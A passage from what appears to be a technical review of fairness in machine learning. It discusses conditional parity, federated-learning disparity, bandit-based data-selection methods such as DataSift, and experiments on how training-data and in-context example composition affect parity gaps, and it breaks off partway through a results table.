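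The argument for conditioning on income is that a lender has a good reason to consider income but not sex. If people with the same income are equally likely to repay, the lender in the table turns away women who are as creditworthy as the men it accepts. Ordinary parity would not reveal this. A lender that accepts men and women at the same rate at each income level can also fail ordinary parity because of income differences it did not create.

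The main objection is that income may itself result from discrimination. In the unequal-incomes version of Part C, where income accounts for the whole difference of −32 points, a model that reproduced the labels would pass the conditional test. If employers had underpaid the protected group for years, the model's predictions would perpetuate that disadvantage. Dwork and colleagues describe a related rationale for affirmative action, that measured merit doesn't fully reflect potential left undeveloped by unequal access to resources. On this view, it can make sense to compare the strongest members of one group with the strongest of the other, even if their measurements differ.

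Ghassemi and colleagues let the user choose which features count as legitimate. Since that choice can change a gap from −32 points to 0, an audit that reports only the conditional figure hides its most important assumption. Reporting both figures and naming the features is better.

Conditional parity doesn't remove the conflict with accuracy either. In the unequal-approval version of Part C, a perfect classifier has gaps of −50 points among people with higher incomes and −20 among the rest. Sampling error also grows as the comparisons get finer. Dividing Part C into ten income levels would leave about 25 people per group at each level. At Part C's overall base rates, the standard error of each gap would again be about 13 points.

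### Local and global fairness in federated learning

In federated learning, local fairness concerns the gap between demographic groups at each client, and global fairness concerns that gap over all clients together. In *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, Hamman and Dutta identify what makes the two differ.

They measure disparity by mutual information, the number of bits that a person's prediction reveals about the person's group. It is zero exactly when parity holds. For local disparity, they average this quantity over the clients, weighted by size. They then divide both measures into components that can't be negative:

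global disparity = unique + redundant

local disparity = unique + masked

Unique disparity appears at both levels. For example, a model that approves only men at every bank is unfair locally and globally.

Redundant disparity arises when the groups are unevenly spread across the clients. Suppose two banks have the same number of customers, with 90% women at the first and 90% men at the second. The model approves everyone at the second bank and nobody at the first. Men and women at the same bank are treated the same, so local disparity is zero. Overall, the model approves 10% of women and 90% of men, a gap of −80 points, or 0.53 bits of disparity. Parts A and B show the same effect in labels.

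Masked disparity arises when gaps between groups at different clients cancel out. If the model approves only men at one bank and only women at another, and both groups are evenly spread across the banks, the global disparity is zero but the local disparity is as large as possible.

If every client has the same mix of groups, there is no redundant disparity, and local fairness guarantees global fairness. Hamman and Dutta split the Adult data, in which about a third of the people are women, between two clients. When both clients had roughly that share of women, most of the disparity was unique. As the clients' shares of women moved apart, unique disparity fell and the other two kinds rose.

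The type of disparity also affects how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer. When most of the disparity is redundant, increasing global fairness reduces accuracy, but increasing local fairness barely does. When most of it is masked, increasing local fairness reduces accuracy more than increasing global fairness does.

Heilmann and colleagues argue that a single global check can create an "illusion of fairness", especially when clients have different fairness problems. One hospital's data may disadvantage an ethnic group, and another's may disadvantage women. Correcting only for sex wouldn't address the first hospital's problem and could make it worse. Even when all clients have racial disparities, the disadvantaged group may differ from client to client, and methods that focus on the group with the largest overall gap can leave the others unprotected.

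As with Kitagawa's method, counts are enough to check both levels. If each client reports how many people it has by group, label and prediction, a coordinator can calculate every client's base rate difference, parity gap and error rates, then calculate the global figures from the summed counts. A phone with data on a few dozen people can report its counts too, but the parity gap calculated from them alone will be mostly noise.

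## Choosing training data by base rate difference: the DataSift method

If an audit finds a large parity gap, engineers can try to reduce it by training the model on more data. Some parts of a data pool would narrow the gap and others would widen it, so they have to choose which records to add. DataSift, a method by Jahid Hasan and Romila Pradhan of Purdue University, uses the base rate difference to help make that choice.

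Hasan and Pradhan posted the first version of the paper in December 2024 under the title *Data Acquisition for Improving Model Fairness Using Reinforcement Learning*. They later revised it and changed the title to *Selective Data Expansion for Model Performance*. In February 2026 their group, the Responsible Data Science Lab at Purdue, announced that the database conference EDBT had accepted it as a full paper.

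### AutoData and nearby clusters

DataSift builds on AutoData, an earlier method that Chai, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Selective Data Acquisition in the Wild for Model Charging*. AutoData is for engineers who have too few training records but can get more from elsewhere. In the paper's example, engineers want to predict house prices in Kolkata and can add records from Bangalore, Mumbai and Delhi. Training on all the extra records gives predictions far from the true prices, and training on only a selection of them brings the predictions much closer.

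AutoData pools the extra records and groups them with a Gaussian mixture model, regardless of source. It then tests the clusters to identify the useful ones, and each test takes time because it requires retraining the model.

This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The gambler may miss a better machine by always playing the one that has paid best so far, but wastes money on bad machines by continuing to try them all. In AutoData, each cluster is a machine. One play means sampling a small batch from the cluster, retraining the model with it, and measuring the change in performance, Δ, on a validation set of records kept aside for such checks. The batch joins the training set only if Δ is positive.

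Each play also changes the scores of nearby clusters. If the batch came from cluster i, then cluster j receives

r_j = Δ × (1 − d(i,j)/τ)

Here d(i,j) is the distance between the two clusters on a scale from 0 to 1, and clusters at or beyond the cutoff τ receive nothing. Chai and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which for these bell-shaped clusters depends on their centres and spreads.

To choose the next cluster, AutoData calculates an upper confidence bound for each one:

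U_j = R_j + α × √[2 ln n / (n_j + 1)]

R_j is the cluster's average score so far, n_j is the number of scores it has received, and n is the total number of scores across all clusters. The square root is large for clusters with few scores, so a cluster can rank high because its average is high or because it has received few scores. The constant α sets the balance between these two factors.

Chai and colleagues work through an example with five clusters, τ = 0.5 and α = 0.05. The first batch comes from Cluster 1 and improves performance by 0.01. Cluster 2 is 0.1 away, so it gets 80% of that reward, or 0.008. The second batch comes from Cluster 5 and lowers performance by 0.01, which also penalises its neighbours, Clusters 2 and 3. The last column below is calculated from their formula.

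| Cluster | Bound after the first batch | Bound after the second batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.052 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.053 |

AutoData next picks Cluster 5, even though the successful batch came from Cluster 1. Clusters 3, 4 and 5 tie for the highest bound because AutoData has no evidence about them, and it breaks the tie at random. After the batch from Cluster 5 fails, AutoData picks Cluster 4 because that cluster still has no scores.

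AutoData improved performance by up to 14.8% on tables and 8.3% on images. Sharing rewards with neighbouring clusters makes sense for accuracy, since similar records tend to affect a model in similar ways. But Hasan and Pradhan argue that it doesn't work for fairness, because neighbouring clusters can have very different label rates across groups. Suppose the invented Parts C and D were 0.1 apart, like Clusters 1 and 2. A successful batch from Part D would give Part C 80% of Part D's reward, even though adding Part C to the invented training set T widens the gap between the groups' base rates.

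### How DataSift selects records

DataSift keeps the bandit and changes the way it shares rewards. It also chooses the records within a batch more carefully. In its current form the method works like this:

1. Divide the data pool into parts, for example by clustering, and treat each part as one arm of the bandit.
2. Pick the part with the highest upper confidence bound.
3. Rank the records in that part with an influence function, and take a batch from the top.
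4. Retrain the model with the batch added, and measure the changes in fairness and accuracy.
5. Keep the batch if it passes the test for improvement, and discard it otherwise.
6. Update the rewards of all the parts, and go back to step 2.

An influence function estimates how one additional record would change a model, without retraining it. Training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss, where the loss ℓ measures the error on a record. Adding a record z shifts that minimum slightly. The standard estimate of the resulting change in a fairness measure F is

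change in F ≈ −(1/N) × ∇F · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

N is the number of training records. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) measures how much the loss on the new record changes with each parameter, and ∇F does the same for fairness. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average loss, which measure how sharply the loss on the existing data rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. The engineer calculates ∇F and H once and can then score thousands of candidates with little extra computation.

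In logistic regression, ∇ℓ(z) is the record's features multiplied by the predicted probability minus the label. If the model gives a person a 30% chance of a positive label, the multiplier is −0.7 when the label is positive and +0.3 when it is negative, so the same features push the model in opposite directions depending on the label. Influence ranking can therefore distinguish between a typical record from Part C and one from Part D even if their features are identical.

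The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and it treats each record separately. If the ten records with the best scores are near copies of one another, the tenth adds little once the model has learned from the other nine. Retraining in step 4 guards against this by checking the whole batch.

The DataSift formula for the confidence bound has a small problem, most likely a misplaced bracket. AutoData has 2 ln n/(n_j + 1) under the square root, but DataSift has 2 ln(n/(n_j + 1)). If n is 100 and n_j is 24, the square root is 0.61 in AutoData and 1.67 in DataSift, so DataSift would keep exploring for much longer. If one part had received every score so far, its logarithm would be negative and the square root would not be a real number.

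### The reward formula

After each batch, part j receives the reward

r_j = ΔF/(1 + |ΔBR_j|) + β × Δacc/(1 + dist)

ΔF is the change in the fairness measure, Δacc is the change in accuracy, and β sets how much accuracy counts. ΔBR_j is the base rate difference of part j, as a proportion between −1 and 1. The last denominator contains the distance between part j and the part that supplied the batch. The 2024 version multiplied its terms instead of adding them. With a sum, a large gain in accuracy can offset a loss of fairness.

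So accuracy rewards still spread according to nearness, while the fairness reward depends on each part's own base rate difference. The idea is that parts where the groups have similar label rates are better places to look for fair training data. This is true of a part with a difference of 0 and the same mix of groups as the training set, but not of every part.

The table shows the fairness reward, without the accuracy term, after a batch that improves F by 4 points and after one that worsens it by 4 points.

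| Part | Size of difference | Factor | After +4 points | After −4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or E | 0 | 1 | +4.0 | −4.0 |
| C or D | 32 points | 0.76 | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Largest possible difference | 100 points | 0.5 | +2.0 | −2.0 |

The factor can't fall below one half, and the difference in reward between Part A and Part C is only about one point here. If β were 1, an accuracy gain of 2 points would give the part that supplied the batch the same advantage over a part at a distance of 1.

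A weak signal could still be useful if it indicated the right direction, but taking the absolute value removes the direction. Parts C and D get the same factor, although one widens T's gap by about 3 points and the other nearly closes it. Parts A, B and E get the highest factor, even though E widens the gap slightly.

The formula also assigns credit oddly, because its fairness term doesn't depend on which part supplied the batch. If a batch from Part D improves fairness by 4 points, Part D earns 3.0 points and Part A earns 4.0. If a batch from Part D makes fairness worse, Part A also takes the larger penalty. If five batches change F by +4, −1, +3, 0 and +2 points, a total of +8, Part A's fairness rewards add up to 8.0 and Part D's to 6.1, whichever parts supplied the batches.

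If the formula applies to every part at every update, the fairness rewards always rank the parts by the size of their base rate differences, which the engineer knew before the first batch. The algorithm therefore can't learn from these rewards that one part is better than another. Only the accuracy and exploration terms depend on which part a batch came from.

When a batch has a negative ΔF, the ranking reverses and favors the parts with the largest base rate differences, because dividing by a larger number makes the penalty smaller. In the paper's worked example, the method responds to a failed batch by choosing the cluster with the smallest penalty next. If the factor is there because parts with small differences are more promising, a failure elsewhere is no reason to favor parts with large ones. Multiplying negative changes by 1 + |ΔBR_j| instead of dividing would preserve the preference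 for small differences whether ΔF is positive or negative.

### When the model favours the protected group

ΔF and the parity gap are both signed, so a move from −10 to −6 points correctly gives a ΔF of +4. But if the model starts with a gap of +10 points in favour of the protected group, a batch that narrows it to +6 gets a ΔF of −4, and a batch that widens it to +14 gets +4. Any decision to keep or discard batches based on these values would also be wrong.

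The same problem arises when a positive prediction is unwelcome. In the Broward County data, a positive label means reoffending. A model trained on this data would probably start with a positive gap for Black defendants, and the formula would reward making it larger.

Swapping the group codes solves the problem only at the start. A batch that takes the gap from −2 to +6 points gets a ΔF of +8, while one that brings it to zero gets only +2. The simplest correction is to define ΔF as the old absolute gap minus the new absolute gap. Overshooting to +6 would then score −4, and reaching zero would score +2. The problem may not have affected the published experiments, either because every model started out biased against the protected group or because the code differs from the formula.

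### Labels in the pool

The 2024 abstract describes the task as acquiring "additional labeled data points", but the revision calls the pool unlabeled. If the pool really has no labels, the engineer can't calculate the base rate differences before choosing a part. The influence function also requires labels, as the 30% example showed.

To get around this, a data seller could publish four counts for each part without revealing any individual record. An engineer could also buy a small sample from each part to estimate that part's base rate difference. But if both groups have a base rate of 40%, the absolute difference in a sample of 25 people per group averages about 11 percentage points. That would lower the factor from 1 to about 0.9, a sizeable error when Part C's true factor is 0.76.

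Replacing the missing labels with the current model's predictions would be worse. Each part's base rate difference would then be the model's parity gap on that part, so Part C and Part D would look the same if each group had the same features in both parts.

If the labels are available, it is better to use them to calculate how adding the part would change the base rate difference in the training set. The four counts used to calculate the base rate difference are enough for this. The change is +18.6 points for Part D and −3.2 for Part C, so the engineer can tell them apart before retraining. The calculation covers only the labels, so the engineer would still have to retrain the model to confirm the effect on predictions.

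### Results on six datasets

Hasan and Pradhan tested DataSift on six datasets. They split the records into training, validation and test sets and a data pool in the ratio 1:2:2:10, and set a fairness threshold of 0.01, which for a parity gap is one percentage point. In the main results, DataSift acquired between 4% and 6% of the pool for every dataset except ACSEmployment, a census task of predicting whether someone has a job, where it acquired 8%.

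The pool is ten times as large as the training set, so taking 4–6% of it makes the training set 40–60% larger, and taking 8% makes it 80% larger. A model that starts with so little data may become fairer just because it has more records. Chen and colleagues found that, on the Adult data, a larger training set narrows the gap in error rates even without selection. The right comparison for a selected batch is therefore a random batch of the same size.

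The threshold is also strict relative to sampling error. With positive prediction rates of around 40%, a validation set would need about 4,800 people in each group to bring the standard error of the parity gap down to one percentage point. In a smaller set, an algorithm that selects batches for reducing the measured gap will sometimes select ones that reduced it only by chance, which is why the separate test set matters.

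A model can have perfect parity and be useless, so Hasan and Pradhan report accuracy as well as fairness. They also tested a reward that used only base rates, which improved fairness but often lowered accuracy. Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising if the test records have unequal base rates, because closing the parity gap then raises the minimum number of errors.

The test of this reward used a version of DataSift that draws random batches from the chosen part, so the improvement in fairness can't come from influence ranking. This gives some support to using base rates, but it doesn't show how much they add when influence ranking is also used. The full method looks at individual records, whose labels and features determine the direction in which they push the model, so a good ranking could find helpful records even in a badly chosen part.

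Discarding unsuccessful batches could also produce some of the improvement, since even an algorithm that picked parts at random would tend to reduce the gap if it kept only the batches that reduced it. A direct test of the base rate factor would shuffle the base rate differences among the parts and leave everything else unchanged. If the method then did as well as before, the factor would not be contributing to the improvement.

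The number of iterations DataSift needed depended on how the pool was divided: two with clusters, three with strata (parts whose members share chosen characteristics) and eight with American states. The difference between clusters and strata is too small to mean much. States did clearly worse, perhaps because people within a state vary so much that a batch from one state resembles a batch from another. In the 2024 version, choosing among parts with evenly distributed records did no better than choosing at random, because a bandit algorithm can't improve on random choice when every arm gives the same reward.

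### Choosing data by errors

Most other methods for choosing data don't use label rates. *Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2021) fits a learning curve for each slice of the training data, showing how the model's loss falls as the slice grows. The first few records usually reduce the loss much more than later ones, so it may be worth spending the budget on a slice whose curve is still steep. The system calculates how many records to buy for each slice and updates the curves as new data arrive, because records from one slice can also affect the model's loss on another.

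Tae and Whang define unfairness as the average absolute difference between a slice's loss and the loss on the whole dataset. In their example, two slices of equal size have losses of 5 and 3. The overall loss is 4, so the unfairness is 1. Buying more data for the first slice only makes it the larger slice and lowers its loss to 2. The overall loss is then 2.4, and the unfairness is 0.5.

This measure suits a company that wants its product to work equally well in every region, but it can miss parity gaps completely. A perfect classifier has the same loss everywhere, so its unfairness under this definition is 0 on Parts C and D, even though its parity gaps there are −32 and +32 points.

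### Buying from sellers with hidden biases

*Surviving in Diverse Biases* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes two methods for buyers who can't inspect a dataset before paying for it. The first, KDA, buys a small sample from every seller and tests the current model on it. A high error rate suggests that a dataset contains something new, so KDA spends the rest of the budget on the mix of datasets with the most errors, as long as the estimated parity or equalized-odds gap stays below a limit.

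A parity gap doesn't depend on the labels, so this part of the signal would not separate Parts C and D if their features were the same for each group. The error rate might separate them, because protected people mostly have lower label rates in T. A model trained on T would probably make more mistakes on Part D, where the pattern is reversed.

The second method, RDA, is a bandit like DataSift. It buys a few records at a time and keeps a probability distribution for each seller's chance of supplying useful ones. At each step it draws a random value from every distribution and buys from the seller with the highest value. It gradually gives older results less weight, because a dataset may stop being useful as the training set changes.

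RDA usually counts a record as useful if the current model gets it wrong and the mistake goes against the model's overall bias. If the model finds more of the positive labels in one group than in the other, RDA counts the positive records it missed in the favoured group as useful. This is puzzling, because training on those records should teach the model to find even more of the favoured group's positive labels.

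Gao and colleagues nevertheless report good results. They divided records from the Adult dataset among five simulated sellers with different levels of gender bias and added errors to 10–20% of the labels. The table gives parity gaps in percentage points for three budgets, with each record costing about one unit.

| Method | Budget 1,000 | Budget 5,000 | Budget 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spending on each seller | 21.5 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
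| KDA without the fairness criterion | 12.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| RDA without the fairness criterion | 31.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| KDA | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| RDA | 7.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

With the smallest budget, accuracy was 60% for equal spending, 73% for KDA and 76% for RDA, so buyers didn't have to give up accuracy for fairness. This is partly because Gao and colleagues removed the bias from the test data by adding a copy of every record with the opposite gender and the same label. The base rate difference in the test data is therefore close to zero, and a perfect classifier would also satisfy parity. On test data like Part C, accuracy and parity would conflict.

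### Influence without group labels in the pool

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Without Harm*, rely on influence alone. Their method needs the sensitive attribute only in a small validation set, which helps when privacy rules prevent engineers from collecting it for everyone. For each candidate record it compares the direction in which the record would move the model with the directions that would reduce the validation set's accuracy loss and fairness loss. The estimated change in the fairness loss is

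−η × ∇ℓ(z) · ∇φ

where η is the size of a training step and φ is the fairness loss. This is simpler than DataSift's kind of influence function because it considers one training step instead of a full retraining, so it doesn't need the matrix H.

The pool has no labels at first, so the method predicts a label for each record. It considers only records that should worsen neither fairness nor accuracy, and selects those with the greatest expected benefit to fairness. Their true labels are then purchased. If the updated model is not accurate enough on the validation set, the method rejects it. Pang and colleagues found that the estimated effects were very close to the real ones for most records.

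This approach handles the missing labels more explicitly than DataSift does, and it doesn't need the base rate difference of a part. Its weakness is that the validation set has to represent the people on whom engineers will use the model. If the groups' label rates in the validation set differ from those in practice, the influence scores will lead engineers to choose the wrong records.

### Weighting records and limiting what they reveal

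Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, weight records that the engineer already has. Their method estimates a separate distribution over model parameters and record weights for each group, then pulls these distributions towards a shared centre. The weights depend on how much the groups differ in which model and which records suit them best.

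DataSift uses a small, fair dataset to guide its choice of training data. Zhang and colleagues assume that the sensitive attribute in this dataset is independent of both the features and the label, so the base rate difference between groups is zero. The method therefore relies on equal base rates in the fair dataset, but it doesn't calculate base rates for any part of the training data. Getting the fair dataset may be the hardest step, especially if the groups really do differ in the outcome.

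*FairBED* (2026) penalizes data for what they reveal about group membership when choosing which data to collect. The penalty tends to steer collection away from the kinds of people among whom group membership is most uncertain. The collected features and the model's output then vary less in the directions that distinguish the groups, which reduces the parity gap. *FairBED* treats this reduction as a side effect and doesn't guarantee it.

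*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive-care data, uses label rates more directly. It selects sources that would correct the mismatch between a subgroup's average label and the base model. Unlike DataSift's absolute difference, this mismatch has a direction, so it can indicate whether the subgroup needs more positive or more negative records.

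## Experiments on how training data composition changes parity

In the invented training set T, adding Part C widens the gap between the groups' base rates, and adding Part D nearly closes it. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained model's parity gap changes in the same way. An engineer could also judge a part by simpler features, such as the share or number of its records from a particular group, or how closely its records resemble the people the model will serve. Several experiments have compared these features or varied them one at a time.

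### Adding one hospital's records to another's

*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, from April 2026, compares three of these features using hospital data. The researchers took 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 patient stays each from eICU, an American intensive-care database. They used emergency, elective and urgent admissions from MIMIC-IV, which covers a medical centre in Boston, as three further sources. They grouped patients by self-reported race.

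For each target hospital, the researchers trained a baseline model on 1,000 of its records and tested it on 400. They then added 1,000 records from another hospital, retrained the model, and measured the change in accuracy for each group. As a control, they added 1,000 more records from the target hospital. In a second experiment, they added only one group's records from the other hospital, up to 1,000. They used three types of model: logistic regression, boosted decision trees, and an LSTM (a neural network for sequences).

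Adding the same records often helped one group and hurt another. At Hospital 458, adding records from any source raised accuracy for Black and white patients but almost always lowered it for patients in the category "Other". Adding more records from the target hospital usually helped, but there was typically another hospital whose records helped more.

The researchers then tested three rules for choosing a source hospital to help a particular group: take the one with the highest share of that group, the most members of it, or the patients most similar to the target hospital's. They measured similarity by how hard it was for a classifier to tell the two hospitals' patients apart. With logistic regression and decision trees, none of these three properties had a statistically significant relationship with the change in a group's accuracy. With the LSTM, all three did, but only for Black patients.

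These null results are weakened by the tiny size of some of the groups. Hospitals 199 and 338 had only 42 and 41 Black patients, so a test set of 400 would include six or seven of them. One extra mistake would then lower the group's accuracy by about 15 points. Some of the LSTM's large gains for Black patients were at these two hospitals.

The Boston tables also appear to contain a mistake. The correlation table lists Black patients' accuracy changes from the main results under Asian patients, and the later groups are also shifted by one column. With the columns realigned, the correlation between the change in a group's share and the change in its accuracy ranges from −0.46 to +0.81. The highest value is for Asian patients, whose share never changed by more than 0.4 percentage points, so changes in share are unlikely to have caused the changes in accuracy. The table for the number of records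 lists the same accuracy changes, although they should come from a different experiment. The case against the three rules therefore depends on the results from the eICU hospitals.

### Mean discrepancy

One quantity did track accuracy. The researchers call it mean discrepancy, and for a group s it is

|P(Ŷ=1 | S=s) − P(Y=1 | S=s)|

Mean discrepancy is the gap between a group's rate of positive predictions and its base rate. It is measured within one group, whereas the base rate difference compares the labels of two groups. On Part C, the earlier example model with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 has a mean discrepancy of 2.8 points for protected people (26.8% positive predictions against a base rate of 24%) and 6.8 points for the others (49.2% against 56%).

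In the hospital data, groups with a larger discrepancy had lower accuracy. When added records reduced a minority group's discrepancy, its accuracy tended to rise.

Part of this relationship is simple arithmetic. Let FP and FN be the shares of a group who are false positives and false negatives. The error rate is FP + FN and the mean discrepancy is |FP − FN|, so

error rate = mean discrepancy + 2 × (the smaller of FP and FN)

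A group's accuracy can therefore never exceed 100% minus its discrepancy. Zhao and Gordon's bound follows from the same step. If a model rarely makes one of the two kinds of mistake, for instance because it predicts death for hardly anyone, the last term nearly vanishes and the discrepancy almost equals the error rate, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. But a low discrepancy doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the two kinds of mistake can cancel out.

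The researchers recommend adding the source that most reduces the discrepancy for the group in question. To measure the reduction, an engineer has to retrain the model with each source and test it on labelled patients, and can then compare the accuracies directly. The rule would save work only if a source's label rates could predict the reduction before any retraining.

Eliminating both groups' discrepancies wouldn't produce parity, because the parity gap would then equal the base rate difference. On Part C, this would widen the example model's parity gap from −22.4 to −32 points.

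### Better data or calibration

The researchers also compared choosing data with calibrating the model after training. To calibrate, they held back 200 records and used isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from the model's scores to observed frequencies. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, median or worst source for each group.

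| Source | Black | Black, calibrated | Other | Other, calibrated | White | White, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

The researchers conclude that the combination improves both the best and the worst outcomes. The table supports the claim about the worst outcomes only for white patients. This may be because white patients make up most of the records at nearly all the hospitals, so a curve fitted to 200 records mainly reflects them.

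They also conclude that choosing good data matters more than calibration. But they compare the best source without calibration to the worst source with calibration, which favours data selection. An engineer would have to try all the sources to learn which is best.

### Missing people and wrong labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, varied group size and label rates separately. In some runs they removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group's training records at random, which leaves the base rate among those who remain roughly unchanged. In others they kept every record but changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels to negative, which lowers its base rate. They did not change the test data.

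The table gives the gap in true positive rates between the groups, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. The models were logistic regressions for the first six rows and neural networks for the two medical image datasets.

| Dataset and attribute | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives changed | All positives changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
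| COMPAS, race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime, race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Census employment, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin images, skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing 80% of the group never changed the gap by more than 3 points. Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight cases, while changing a fifth of the positive labels widened it significantly in four. Ceccon and colleagues report broadly similar patterns for demographic parity and other types of model. They conclude that researchers have overemphasized underrepresentation and that label bias matters more.

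On the Adult data, changing a fifth of women's positive labels to negative moved the base rate difference only from about −20 to −22 points, but raised the gap in true positive rates from 8 to 21 points. The model's cutoff can explain this. Suppose women with a certain education and job have a 60% chance of a high income, so a model with a 50% cutoff gives them all a positive prediction. In the altered data their chance is 48%, so the model gives them all a negative prediction.

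This can only happen if the model can tell women's records from men's. Ceccon and colleagues withheld the sensitive attribute, but other features often predicted it. On Adult, a classifier given a random man and a random woman could tell which was which 93% of the time. The same measure for race was 69% on COMPAS and 68% on the employment data, the two datasets where changing the labels had no significant effect.

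They also warn that a group may be better off left out of the training data than included with a fifth of its positive labels wrong. Leaving it out produced a smaller gap in six of the eight cases, but in most of them the difference was well within the variation between runs. Because the changed labels are deliberately wrong, the experiment doesn't show what happens when an engineer adds a part whose low base rate is accurate.

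*Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (Borza, Estornell and colleagues, 2024) also found that group shares are a poor guide to fairness. It studied data collection from several sites and called a dataset representative if its group shares were close to the population's. More representative training sets frequently led to less fair classifiers, and over-sampling a small group could increase bias against it. Methods that chose data for fairness often over-sampled the majority. This definition of representativeness doesn't involve labels, so a perfectly representative dataset can have any base rate difference.

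Representation can still matter a great deal. Borza and colleagues cite the Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948 with almost entirely white participants and produced a formula for heart disease risk that was inaccurate for other groups. When researchers refitted the formula to racially diverse cohorts, using the same risk factors, it performed comparably across groups. These results are compatible if the importance of representation depends on whether the features predict the label in the same way in every group. A model can learn most of what it needs from one group if they do, but otherwise it needs enough records from each.

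### Setting the base rate difference directly

*DecodingTrust*, the 2023 evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, includes a more direct test that uses in-context learning. The user puts labelled examples in the prompt, and the model predicts the label of a new case. The examples act as a very small training set, although the model's parameters don't change.

The researchers turned records from the Adult dataset into sentences and gave each model 32 examples. They set men's base rate in the examples 0, 50 or 100 percentage points above women's. At 100 points, every man had a high income and no woman did. Men and women had equal base rates in the 200-person test set, so a perfect classifier would have had no parity gap.

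| Men's base rate minus women's, in the examples | 0 | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, parity gap | 3.3 points | 2.6 points | 12 points |
| GPT-4, parity gap | 10 points | 11 points | 28 points |
| GPT-3.5, accuracy | 61.5% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4, accuracy | 72.0% | 78.5% | 79.0% |

The models became less fair when the examples were completely one-sided, but nearly all of the increase in the parity gap came between base rate differences of 50 and 100 points. Part C's difference, 32 points in absolute value, is in the range where the gap barely changed.

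The test set was also small. With 100 men and 100 women, the standard error of a single gap would be up to 7 points. GPT-4's 18-point increase is therefore probably real, but GPT-3.5's increase of about 9 points is less certain. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect at 50 points.

In a second experiment, the examples had equal base rates, but men's base rate in the test set was 50 points higher than women's. Without examples, GPT-4 had a parity gap of 71 points, well above the 50-point gap in the labels. It fell to 38 points with 16 examples and 30 with 32. GPT-3.5's gap fell from 46 to 19 points. Accuracy dropped by about 10 points for both models, and some loss was unavoidable because a gap below 50 points on this test set requires mistakes. The experiment didn't include 32 unbalanced examples on the same test set, so part of the improvement may come from having examples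 at all.

### Balancing groups among the examples

Later studies of in-context learning mostly changed group shares. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) tested models pretrained on many tables to use labelled rows as examples. On eight datasets, equalizing group sizes by randomly dropping members of the larger group reduced unfairness only marginally. This would be expected, because random dropping leaves each group's base rate, and so the difference between them, about the same.

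Choosing examples whose group was hard to predict from their features worked better. On the Adult dataset, it cut one model's parity gap from 17.0 to 5.5 points but lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 82.1%. Kenfack and colleagues attribute the improvement to the chosen examples lacking information about group membership. But the selection could also have changed the groups' label rates, so the cause isn't certain.

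Group shares seem to matter more in a study of medical images. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, showed models a few labelled glaucoma cases before asking about a new one. They picked the examples at random, by similarity to the new case, or from clusters. For gender, race and ethnicity, they measured imbalance as the largest group's share of the examples minus the smallest group's. This imbalance had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap between the highest and lowest group accuracy.

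That correlation comes from nine points, one for each combination of method and attribute, and mostly reflects differences between the attributes. Accuracy gaps were small for gender, where the examples were fairly balanced, and large for ethnicity, where the examples were very unbalanced. The pattern could reverse within a single attribute. For ethnicity, random selection had the greatest imbalance, at 86 points, but the smallest accuracy gap, at 8.5 points, while selection from clusters had an imbalance of 75 points and a gap of 12.7 points. The ethnicity gaps may also be large partly by chance, since accuracy is harder to measure for the smaller groups.

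Li and colleagues propose selecting equal numbers of examples for each combination of group and label, which also equalizes the base rates. Their method had the smallest accuracy gap for ethnicity, but its gap for race was larger than that of any of the three ordinary methods. Its figures in a second table are the same as those for selection by similarity in the first, so at least one of the tables is probably wrong.

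### Changing labels within one group

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, gave GPT-4o-mini 16 examples and varied both how many came from the protected group and how many had a favourable label. The table gives absolute parity gaps in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Half protected, half favourable | All protected, half favourable | All protected, all favourable |
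|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 15.6 | 15.2 | 12.8 |
| Adult, race | 15.1 | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| COMPAS, sex | 1.5 | 7.0 | 18.3 |
| COMPAS, race | 55.1 | 50.5 | 55.3 |
| Credit, sex | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Credit, age | 6.7 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

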